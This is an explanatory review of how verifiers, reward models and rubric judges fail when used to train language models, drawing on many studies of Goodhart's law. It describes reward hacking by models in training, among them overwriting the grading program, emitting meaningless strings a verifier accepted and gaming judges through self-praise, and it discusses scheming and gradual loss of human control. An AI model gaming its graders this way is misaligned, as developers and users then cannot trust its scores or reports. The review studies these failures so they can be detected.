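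*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation of 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen:

| Variant | Why the measure and the goal separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure includes noise, so picking high scores also picks luck | A basketball team that chooses players by height alone |
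| Extremal | High scores lie outside the range where the measure worked | A wind gauge in winds beyond its design limits |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure without raising what used to go with it | A teacher who drills test-taking skills |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | People who breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

### The verifier's score on a single task

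Within a task, the goal is a good response and the measure is the verifier's score. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law comes from luck. Suppose a score equals true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally. A model version that scores 20 points above average is then expected to be only 10 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this variant is the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much of a high score to discount. GRPO applies no such discount, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a sound solution in the same group.

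A reward model's bias towards long answers can be an example of the causal variant. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, long answers may be better only because they tend to be more informative, so making an answer longer doesn't in itself improve it. A rule that compares only final answers avoids this problem because it ignores length.

Extremal effects appear when training pushes a model towards outputs that the verifier's designers never considered. Many cases of reward hacking are extremal effects.

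The adversarial variant requires an agent with different goals, and it's debatable whether a model in training qualifies. The algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, so a model can come to exploit a verifier without having any aim of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applied the term only to a model that actively manipulates the measure, and considered the models of 2022 too weak for that. *Checking the Checkers* covers later experiments in which a model could overwrite the program that graded it. In one, a small model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the programming problems.

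### The suite as a measure of usefulness

Across tasks, the measure is performance on the suite and the goal is usefulness for everything people want done. The causal variant of Goodhart's law fits best. People's contest results correlate with their wider mathematical ability because talent and study contribute to both. Training a model on contest problems raises its contest results directly, so they are weaker evidence of its other abilities. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about two school tests whose scores usually agree. If a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, the scores will probably agree less.

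In early 2025, models did much better on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on olympiad proofs, which is a sign of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. A person with the same examination scores would have done far better on the olympiad, so the usual relationship between scores on the two contests didn't hold for these models.

At this level, the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves organizations. A developer that wants good benchmark results has a different goal from a customer who uses those results to choose a model. The developer can serve its own goal by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark, even without intending to deceive anyone. Sutskever suggested that developers do this inadvertently.

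### Effects on the unchecked part of quality

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose quality is the sum of a checked part and an unchecked part, each starting at 50. Training raises the checked part by 30 points, and each of those points changes the unchecked part by s points.

| Effect on the unchecked part | s | Checked | Unchecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50 | 50 | 100 |
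| Helps | +0.5 | 80 | 65 | 145 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Harms it slightly | −0.5 | 80 | 35 | 115 |
| Harms it badly | −1.5 | 80 | 5 | 85 |

The developer sees a score of 80 in all four outcomes. With equal weights, training does more harm than good only if s is below −1. But if a user cares three times as much about the unchecked part, the threshold rises to −1/3, and even slight harm becomes a net loss, with the total value falling from 200 to 185.

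*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In the example, the weak form corresponds to s = −1 and the strong form to anything lower. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If the distribution has a long tail, so that very large gaps are common enough, the highest scores tend to come from those gaps instead of from real quality. A verifier that is often slightly wrong may therefore be safer to train against than one that is nearly always right but occasionally gives full marks to nonsense.

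Findings from training experiments fit each case, though benchmark points are only a rough substitute for units of quality:

- **Helps.** When Mistral trained a model on mathematics alone, its mathematics score rose by 30.3 points and its code score by 15.6, which gives an s of about +0.5.
- **Leaves it alone.** In Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment, training on mathematics or code did little for law, finance or medicine.
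- **Harms it.** The coding model Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 30.1 points in its own domain and lost 23.3 outside it, an s of about −0.8. That is a net gain only for someone who cares about programming nearly as much as everything else, or more.

The value of s can also change during a training run. In the overtraining study by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the model's average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose by 0.4 points between the fifth and twentieth passes, while its score with 256 attempts fell by 4.6 points. If variety is the unchecked quality, s was about −11 by then. A measure can be a good target early in training and a bad one later, so a developer who tests for side effects only near the start may miss them.

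### Random errors and exploitable errors

So far the verifier has measured the checked part correctly. Real verifiers also accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Let a be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the average difference in reward is

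J = 1 − a − b.

If a is 10% and b is 20%, J is 0.7, so the learning signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect verifier. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this somewhat. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 training makes wrong answers more likely.

*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies published up to September 2026, concludes that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning as long as J is positive, but slower learning can still produce a worse model when training has a fixed length. In one set of coding experiments with J at 0.3, the final score fell from 20.8 to 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and to 14.6 when most were false acceptances. In a study that also penalized drift from the original model, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

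Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one arithmetic experiment, researchers made the verifier accept any response that contained a certain word. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct grading. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

A low error rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate during training. If only one rollout in 100 contains the word, the verifier errs on at most 1% of rollouts. But on a problem that the model can't solve, that rollout may be the only one in a group of eight to receive a reward, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. Training then makes the word more common, which increases the verifier's error rate.

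Some errors follow a pattern that the model can't exploit, such as wrong entries in an answer key, and the damage they do grows with their number. When researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes, replacing 10% of them lowered scores by 1.5 points on average, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8. The second drop seems small for an answer key with no correct answers, and is reminiscent of the finding that rewarding wrong answers can raise scores.

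These conclusions come from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. None studied how verifier errors affect the training of agents, although audits have found many flaws in the software tests that agents train on.

### Rules, judges and trained verifiers

Rule-based verifiers rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject more correct ones as models improve. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, they accepted as few as 78% of the correct answers on a difficult set of problems. Stronger models solve problems whose answers are more complicated, and hand-written rules have more trouble matching those answers.

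The researchers tried to recover these answers by adding a small language model that judged only what the rules had rejected. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by GRPO with each verifier:

| Verifier | Best average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% |
| Rules, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the same small model after training as a verifier | 55.6% |

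The model in training learned to exploit the specially trained verifier, which should have been the best of the three. Of the correct answers the rules had rejected, this verifier recognized 62%, up from 49% before its own training, and its precision had also improved. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses got worse. The model had learned to produce single symbols or long strings of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. This is a clear extremal effect, since the verifier had been trained on ordinary answers and was now grading a different kind of output.

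The general model had similar weaknesses when the researchers tested it with misleading answers, but the model in training never found them. The researchers suspect the model in training wasn't capable enough, in which case a stronger one might find them. Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, and one of them held up throughout a training run.

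*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares specially trained verifiers with general models acting as judges. It describes the faults of rule-based verifiers as a motivation but doesn't include such verifiers in the comparison. The benchmark has about 4,000 university-level or competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with answers from one model and human judgements of whether each answer is correct.

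When the verifiers received full responses and had to give a short verdict, the trained verifier xVerify-8B-I was right 90% of the time and accepted 85% of the correct answers. The general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 84% of the time and accepted 94% of the correct answers. These figures imply that xVerify accepted about one wrong answer in 16 and Qwen about one in four, which makes J about 0.8 for xVerify and 0.7 for Qwen. But xVerify accepted only 56% of correct mathematics answers, so training with it would often penalize correct answers.

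*VerifyBench* measures performance on a fixed set of answers, which can reveal little about training, as the collapse at 450 steps shows. A developer also has to consider what kind of answers the suite contains, because *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters much more when answers are hard to verify.

### Getting what can be measured

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their users and developers intend, had a broader version of this worry before RLVR existed. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he should. A system can get better at persuading him by trying many strategies and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping him decide, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Christiano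 draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

He argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search far more strategies than people can. Institutions will use measurable stand-ins, such as profit or the number of complaints, for what they want. At first, people will notice when these fail and correct them. As the systems become too complicated to understand, people will have to find the corrections, too, by trial and error against some measure. He expects human intentions to gradually lose their influence over society, possibly without any moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

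RLVR is a good example of the early part of this argument. AI systems have also been found to raise more donations than professional canvassers, an advance in persuasion, which is the measurable half of Christiano's first contrast. The later steps are predictions about society, which training experiments can't test. In the comments on the post, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that a gradual decline would be unstable. He argued that people with reasonably well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly all control.

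### Automating alignment research

The gap could matter most for research on alignment itself. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, wants AI to do much of this work because human researchers may be too few and too slow. He divides research by how people evaluate it:

- **"Number go up"** research tries to improve a clear metric, such as how often a model flatters its users.
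- **Normal science** requires judgement about whether an experiment was well designed or an explanation fits the data, but further experiments and mathematics can help settle disagreements.
- **Conceptual research** has no such check available when people need one, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing. Examples include theories of agency, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and overall plans for safety.

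The categories depend on which checks are available, not on how original the ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because experiments and mathematics could test it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, and he would then use those automated researchers to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a plan that starts similarly. Developers build agents that can run alignment experiments, and they confirm that the agents aren't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Isolated reward hacking doesn't count as scheming under the paper's definition, so an agent could pass this test and still produce research that only looks good to whoever grades it.

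Companies also need to evaluate research in biology, business strategy and other profitable fields, so Carlsmith expects them to work hard on the general problem of evaluation. But he cautions that a company may not get another chance after trusting a flawed argument that a powerful system is safe, as it would after a failed training run. Developers may also automate hard-to-check work by training models on clear metrics until their abilities carry over. If the abilities carry over poorly, as much of the evidence on open-ended tasks suggests, this may require far more powerful models, with a greater risk of scheming.

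A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's *can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people can ultimately judge work on making AI more capable by revenue or chip production, but have only their own fallible judgement to assess alignment work. Alignment research might therefore be harder to automate, no matter how much effort goes into it. Carlsmith is less certain of this. He finds current models decent at philosophy, and notes that conceptual work has the advantage of not having to wait for experiments.

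Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten measurable alignment failures. This result supports Carlsmith's optimism about the parts of alignment research that people can measure. It doesn't test the conceptual part, because someone had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. It also wouldn't show that the automated researchers could identify a failure nobody had thought of, or judge whether a complete safety plan was sound.

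### Could open-ended training make the problem worse?

Training on more open-ended tasks could cover skills that exact checks miss, but the rewards for those tasks usually come from human approval or a model's judgement, both of which can be easier to exploit than an exact check. DeepSeek used rules for reasoning tasks for this reason. A developer who replaces a narrow but accurate check with a broad judge that is easy to exploit might distort a skill that training had previously only neglected.

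Rewarding human approval trains a model to write more persuasive responses as well as better ones, because a response earns its reward by convincing someone that it is good. That person may not be able to tell persuasiveness from quality. Models can grade even more leniently than people, as o3-mini did with its own olympiad proofs.

*Checking the Checkers* accepts the case for rule-based verifiers but adds that a judge's false acceptances are especially dangerous only if the model in training can learn to trigger them. Rule-based verifiers can fail in the same way when they check a stand-in for the real task. On one logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule that explained some labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether the labels were right. Models trained by RLVR learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

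In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank under a different judge but didn't disappear. This suggests that open-ended training can bring real benefits as well as inflated scores. Developers who train against a judge can check for inflation by regularly having people or a second judge grade a sample of the same responses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* detected the reward hacking by comparing the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's.

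## Can tasks without a verifier be brought into training?

Developers can train models on many tasks that lack an exact check, but they need a substitute for the verifier, such as a reference answer, a written list of criteria or another model's judgement. DeepSeek's proof grader and the reward models that score chat are two such substitutes. Researchers have tried others that cover a wider range of tasks. Some extend training to new subjects but still require a short answer, while others can score advice and explanations but produce scores that a model can learn to inflate.

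### Rewriting tasks as short-answer questions

Many subjects outside mathematics and code have questions with short answers, and a developer can collect them. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, did this in four steps:

1. They started with about 5 million questions and instructions from websites such as StackExchange, went back to the original pages, and dropped every item without a clearly identifiable human-written answer.
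2. Gemini 1.5 Pro selected the questions whose short answers could be verified, which left about 1 million.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each question by subject, type of answer and difficulty. The researchers then removed mathematics below university level, because mathematics made up too much of the set.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted each question eight times, and the researchers dropped those it always or never got right.

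About 230,000 questions remained, less than 5% of the starting pool, in subjects that included physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities.

Rule-based verifiers handle such varied answers poorly, so Ma and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compare answers with the reference. It takes the question, the reference answer and the final answer being checked, generates some reasoning, and outputs true or false. In one example, the reference answer for the work needed to push a box one metre is 4.9 J. A rule-based verifier rejected "4.9 N·m", which is the same quantity in equivalent units, but the trained model accepted it.

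A 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 51.6% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, before training on these questions and 62.8% after. Qwen's own instruction-following version of the same base model scored 61.8% without extended reasoning, so on this test the new suite did about as well as ordinary later-stage training. On TheoremQA, which asks university-level questions that rely on theorems, the model trained on the new suite scored 48.3% and Qwen's version scored 42.0%.

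The model also became much better at conversation, but its AlpacaEval score was about the same as after training on mathematics alone, and far below the score after training on chat prompts with a reward model. Yin and colleagues estimate that the *General-Reasoner* training took about 1,500 GPU-hours. Each of their own runs with a 4-billion-parameter model took between 21 and 27 GPU-hours on different hardware.

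Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used 638,000 multiple-choice questions from university-level exams in at least 48 subjects, including law, economics and psychology. They deleted the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference answer. Only 45.4% of the questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 60.3% of the school mathematics problems they also collected.

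They therefore had a language model read the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and output 1 or 0. In one version, the reward was the probability the model gave to "1", such as 0.7. Two large models agreed closely on these verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement). This makes the verdicts more credible, though both models can make the same mistake.

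A 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.0% on the exam questions before training. Imitating the reference answers raised its score to 23.1%, and reinforcement learning with a simple matching rule raised it to 24.2%. Su and colleagues report that training with model-based scores did better than both, beating much larger open models by up to 8.0%.

Both suites still reward only the final answer. Ma and colleagues take away up to half the reward for a correct answer if its length differs from the reference, which discourages useful explanation within the answer. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested Ma and colleagues' answer-matching model on 750 responses to mathematics problems with awkward answers. The model accepted 49.5% of the correct answers, while the best rule-based verifier accepted 68.4% and no incorrect ones. Rules work best in mathematics, so they may compare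 less favourably in other subjects.

Rewriting a task to make it verifiable adds a different task on the same subject, for which v is 1, but leaves v(x) unchanged for the task people wanted done. The training suite can then include an exam question about which court can hear a case, but still not the task of drafting a contract that both sides will sign.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

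A developer can avoid comparing answers altogether by measuring how likely the model itself is to give the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues call their version VeriFree. The model reads a question x and writes some reasoning z. The training system then places the reference answer y* after that reasoning and calculates the probability the model gives to it. Training maximizes

E[π_θ(y* | x, z)],

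where π_θ is the model and the average is over questions and the reasoning it samples.

Suppose the model gives "4.9 J" a probability of 0.8 after one chain of reasoning and 0.1 after another. These probabilities are the chains' rewards. They are also the average rewards the chains would get if the model sampled many final answers after each one, with an exact match scoring 1 and anything else 0. The method therefore has the same objective as exact matching, but its reward doesn't depend on which final answer the model happens to sample.

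It also has the same weakness as exact matching. If the model gives "4.9 J" a probability of 0.5 and "4.9 N·m" a probability of 0.4, it is 90% likely to answer correctly but gets a reward of only 0.5. Longer answers make this worse, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 0.9 per token, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 and a 20-token answer 0.12. Averaging the token probabilities would remove the penalty for length, but the reward would still depend on the reference's exact wording.

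The reference text is the method's only source of information about what is correct. Without it, the method could only measure the probability of the model's own answer, which shows how confident the model is, not whether it is right. The reference can be long. Tao and colleagues cite work by Gurung and Lapata that trained models to plan the next chapter of a story, with a reward based on the likelihood of the author's actual chapter. But that chapter is only one of many good continuations, and this kind of reward favours plans that make it likely.

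Zhou and colleagues report that VeriFree matches or beats training with a model-based verifier on MMLU-Pro, two sets of graduate-level questions, and mathematics. It also takes less computing power, because no verifier has to stay in memory during training. *RLPR* (2025) describes another method that needs no verifier and trains on the non-mathematics questions from *General-Reasoner*. Both studies tested reasoning on questions with definite answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as writing essays or giving advice.

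### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a model judge applies to a response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical amount), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

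The table shows the rubric in shortened form, with the weights the researchers used in training. The last column shows the marks for a response that calculates the dose correctly but recommends giving all 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
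| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says that the blood values call for caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j,

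where w_j is the weight of criterion j and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The response in the table earns 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. One that meets everything except the optional criterion earns 0.94. (A rubric with a single criterion, that the answer matches the reference, gives the ordinary RLVR reward.) Because the score is a sum, a dangerous recommendation lowers it without bringing it to zero.

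Training works as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label.
2. The model in training writes 16 responses.
3. GPT-4o-mini marks each criterion as met or not, and the formula combines the marks. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.
4. GRPO compares the 16 scores and updates the model.

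Gunjal and colleagues tested the single-rating version on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different kinds of reward:

| What the judge had when giving its rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
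| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as a reference answer without a rubric. This matters for verifiability bias because rubrics can still work on tasks with no reference answer, where rewriting and reference-probability rewards both fail. Rubrics worked better, though, when the model writing them had a reference answer.

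GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and scored the tests in the main comparison, so some of the reported improvement may come from the trained model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The trained model also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where a lenient judge matters much less, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

### Do models learn to please the judge?

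In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn to exploit the judge, especially a weak one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

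The researchers measured how often all three stronger models rejected criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejection rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

The judges made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They credited a response that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might credit the fourth criterion because the response shows the steps to 780 mEq, even though it never mentions the lower dose. That would raise the dangerous response's score from 0.32 to 0.45.

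Even an accurate judge can reward worse responses if the rubric leaves something out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

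Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the structure of the rubrics explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer might mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should include. The bicarbonate rubric deducts nothing for padding or for an invented fact about another drug. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the pitfall criteria did not change the final score, and suspected that models are poor at predicting which failures to guard against.

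The judges without rubrics were also models, and the large drop in conciseness suggests that they gave longer answers lower scores. But responses also contained more incorrect claims as training went on, so length can't be the only problem. The researchers trained each version only once.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge. The judge added 0.5 to the reward when a response contained certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It did so sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses.

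Self-praise did the most damage in the medical setting. The model scored 36.1 on HealthBench after training with that bias, compared with 47.4 after clean training and 42.8 before training. When trained on instructions with the same bias, it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than after clean training, perhaps because that benchmark's judge also gave self-praising answers higher scores. A bonus of 0.5 is large, so the experiment shows how exploitation develops but doesn't measure how common it is with ordinary judges.

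### Reducing the exploitation of rubrics

A developer can stop training before the damage outweighs the gains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade it every 20 steps on a different set of medical questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. In a similar test on research questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by more than 20 points from its peak.

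The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, so it is too expensive to run on every rollout but affordable for occasional tests. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same responses without it. This measure rose and fell with the stronger judges' scores, and its peak came within 100 steps of theirs in every run.

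Yang and colleagues also tried removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a shortcut that satisfied one criterion wouldn't always earn a reward. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which kept the scores comparable. On research questions, removing half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the model had reached 67.5% at its peak without this change, so stopping at the right time would have helped more than removing criteria did over a long run.

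Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure almost the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together.

Other methods from 2026 change the rubric's content. *RARE* (2026) adapts the rubric during training, because fixed criteria stop distinguishing between responses as the model changes. Once all 16 rollouts meet a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and gives GRPO no training signal. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the model, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. New criteria can cover failures that nobody predicted, but they also make a rising reward harder to interpret, because the standard is changing too.

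### Combining a verifier with a reward model

A rule-based verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can't tell which of two rejected answers is better. A reward model can rank any two answers but often ranks them wrongly. On the 750 mathematics responses that Tao and colleagues examined, the reward model threshold that accepted 91.7% of the correct answers also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones.

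Their method, HERO, lets the verifier set the main level of the reward and uses the reward model to make small adjustments. For each problem, it puts the rollouts into accepted and rejected groups. Within each group, it rescales the reward-model scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If m is the rescaled score, the reward is

- −α + 2αm for a rejected rollout, and
- 1 − β + 2βm for an accepted one.

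With α and β both at 0.1, four rollouts might receive these rewards:

| Rollout | Verifier | Reward-model score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 6 | 1.1 |
| B | Accepts | 2 | 0.9 |
| C | Rejects | 5 | 0.1 |
| D | Rejects | 1 | −0.1 |

C may be a correct answer in a form the verifier couldn't match. It still earns less than B, but more than D. The method also increases the weight of problems on which the reward-model scores vary most, to as much as twice the normal weight.

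The change matters most when the verifier rejects every rollout. A plain 0/1 reward then gives the model nothing to learn from, while HERO still ranks the rollouts. However, if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, the small differences in reward become full-sized advantages. The reward model alone then determines what the model learns from that problem, and its biases can influence training as they do in RLHF.

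Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 easy-to-verify mathematics problems, 2,000 that were hard to verify because their answers had flexible formats, or half of each. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of hard-to-verify problems, where GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. The model scored 47.1% before reinforcement learning.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
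|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead was small after training on hard-to-verify problems. One of the two test sets has only 250 problems, and the model attempted each once, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

The model also did better on hard-to-verify problems after training on easy-to-verify ones than after training on hard-to-verify ones. This suggests that a clean reward can matter more than a close match between training and use. A second, weaker model showed the opposite pattern with HERO, scoring 34.6% after training on hard-to-verify problems and 32.6% after training on easy-to-verify ones. Every problem in the experiment was mathematical and had a reference answer, so the results don't show whether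 the method would work for advice or writing.

A developer can mix tasks that have a verifier with tasks that don't, and use a different reward for each. Yin and colleagues trained a model on equal parts mathematics, rewarded by a verifier, and chat, rewarded by a reward model. It reached 81.0% on MATH500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval. When the reward model was used for both halves, the results were 78.6% and 54.0, so using the verifier improved mathematics slightly but made conversation worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone.

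### The four approaches compared

| Method | Tasks it admits | Cost | What the score can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Short-answer questions in many subjects | Heavy filtering, plus a model to compare answers | Reasoning, explanation and anything else outside the final answer | Good for exam-style tests; conversation improves too, but much less than with chat training |
| Reference probability | Tasks with a reference text, preferably short | No verifier to run, but someone must supply the references | Correct answers in different words | Promising, but mostly from short-answer tests |
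| Rubrics | Advice, explanations and other open-ended tasks | A judge for every rollout; accurate judges cost more | Errors and padding that no criterion covers, and the judge's own mistakes | Real gains early in training; several studies found that models exploit judges |
| Verifier with reward model | In HERO, mathematics with awkward answers | A verifier and a reward model | Faults that the reward model overrates, especially when the verifier rejects every attempt | One study of two models, with inconsistent results on which problems to train on |

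Rubrics cover more of the tasks that the verifiability filter removes than the other methods do, but they also have the best-documented problems. Those problems may be better documented partly because researchers have tested rubrics more rigorously, regrading responses with stronger judges throughout training, while studies of the other methods relied mainly on benchmark scores.

### What developers have disclosed

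The studies above trained open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show which methods developers use for the leading models of 2026. Even when a company publishes a paper on a method, its products may not use it. Some of the researchers also work at companies with an interest in the results. The teams of Gunjal, Mahmoud and Yang include staff of Scale AI, which sells training data, and HERO comes from Meta.

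Yin and colleagues say that developers often combine verifiers and reward models in production, citing the technical reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Those reports and OpenAI's brief remarks about grading olympiad proofs date from 2025, so they don't show how much of any company's 2026 training used rubrics, reference probabilities or combined rewards.

A developer could make this much clearer without publishing its tasks by reporting what share of its training prompts each kind of reward scored and which model acted as the judge. Outsiders could then see how much of the suite still relied on exact checks.
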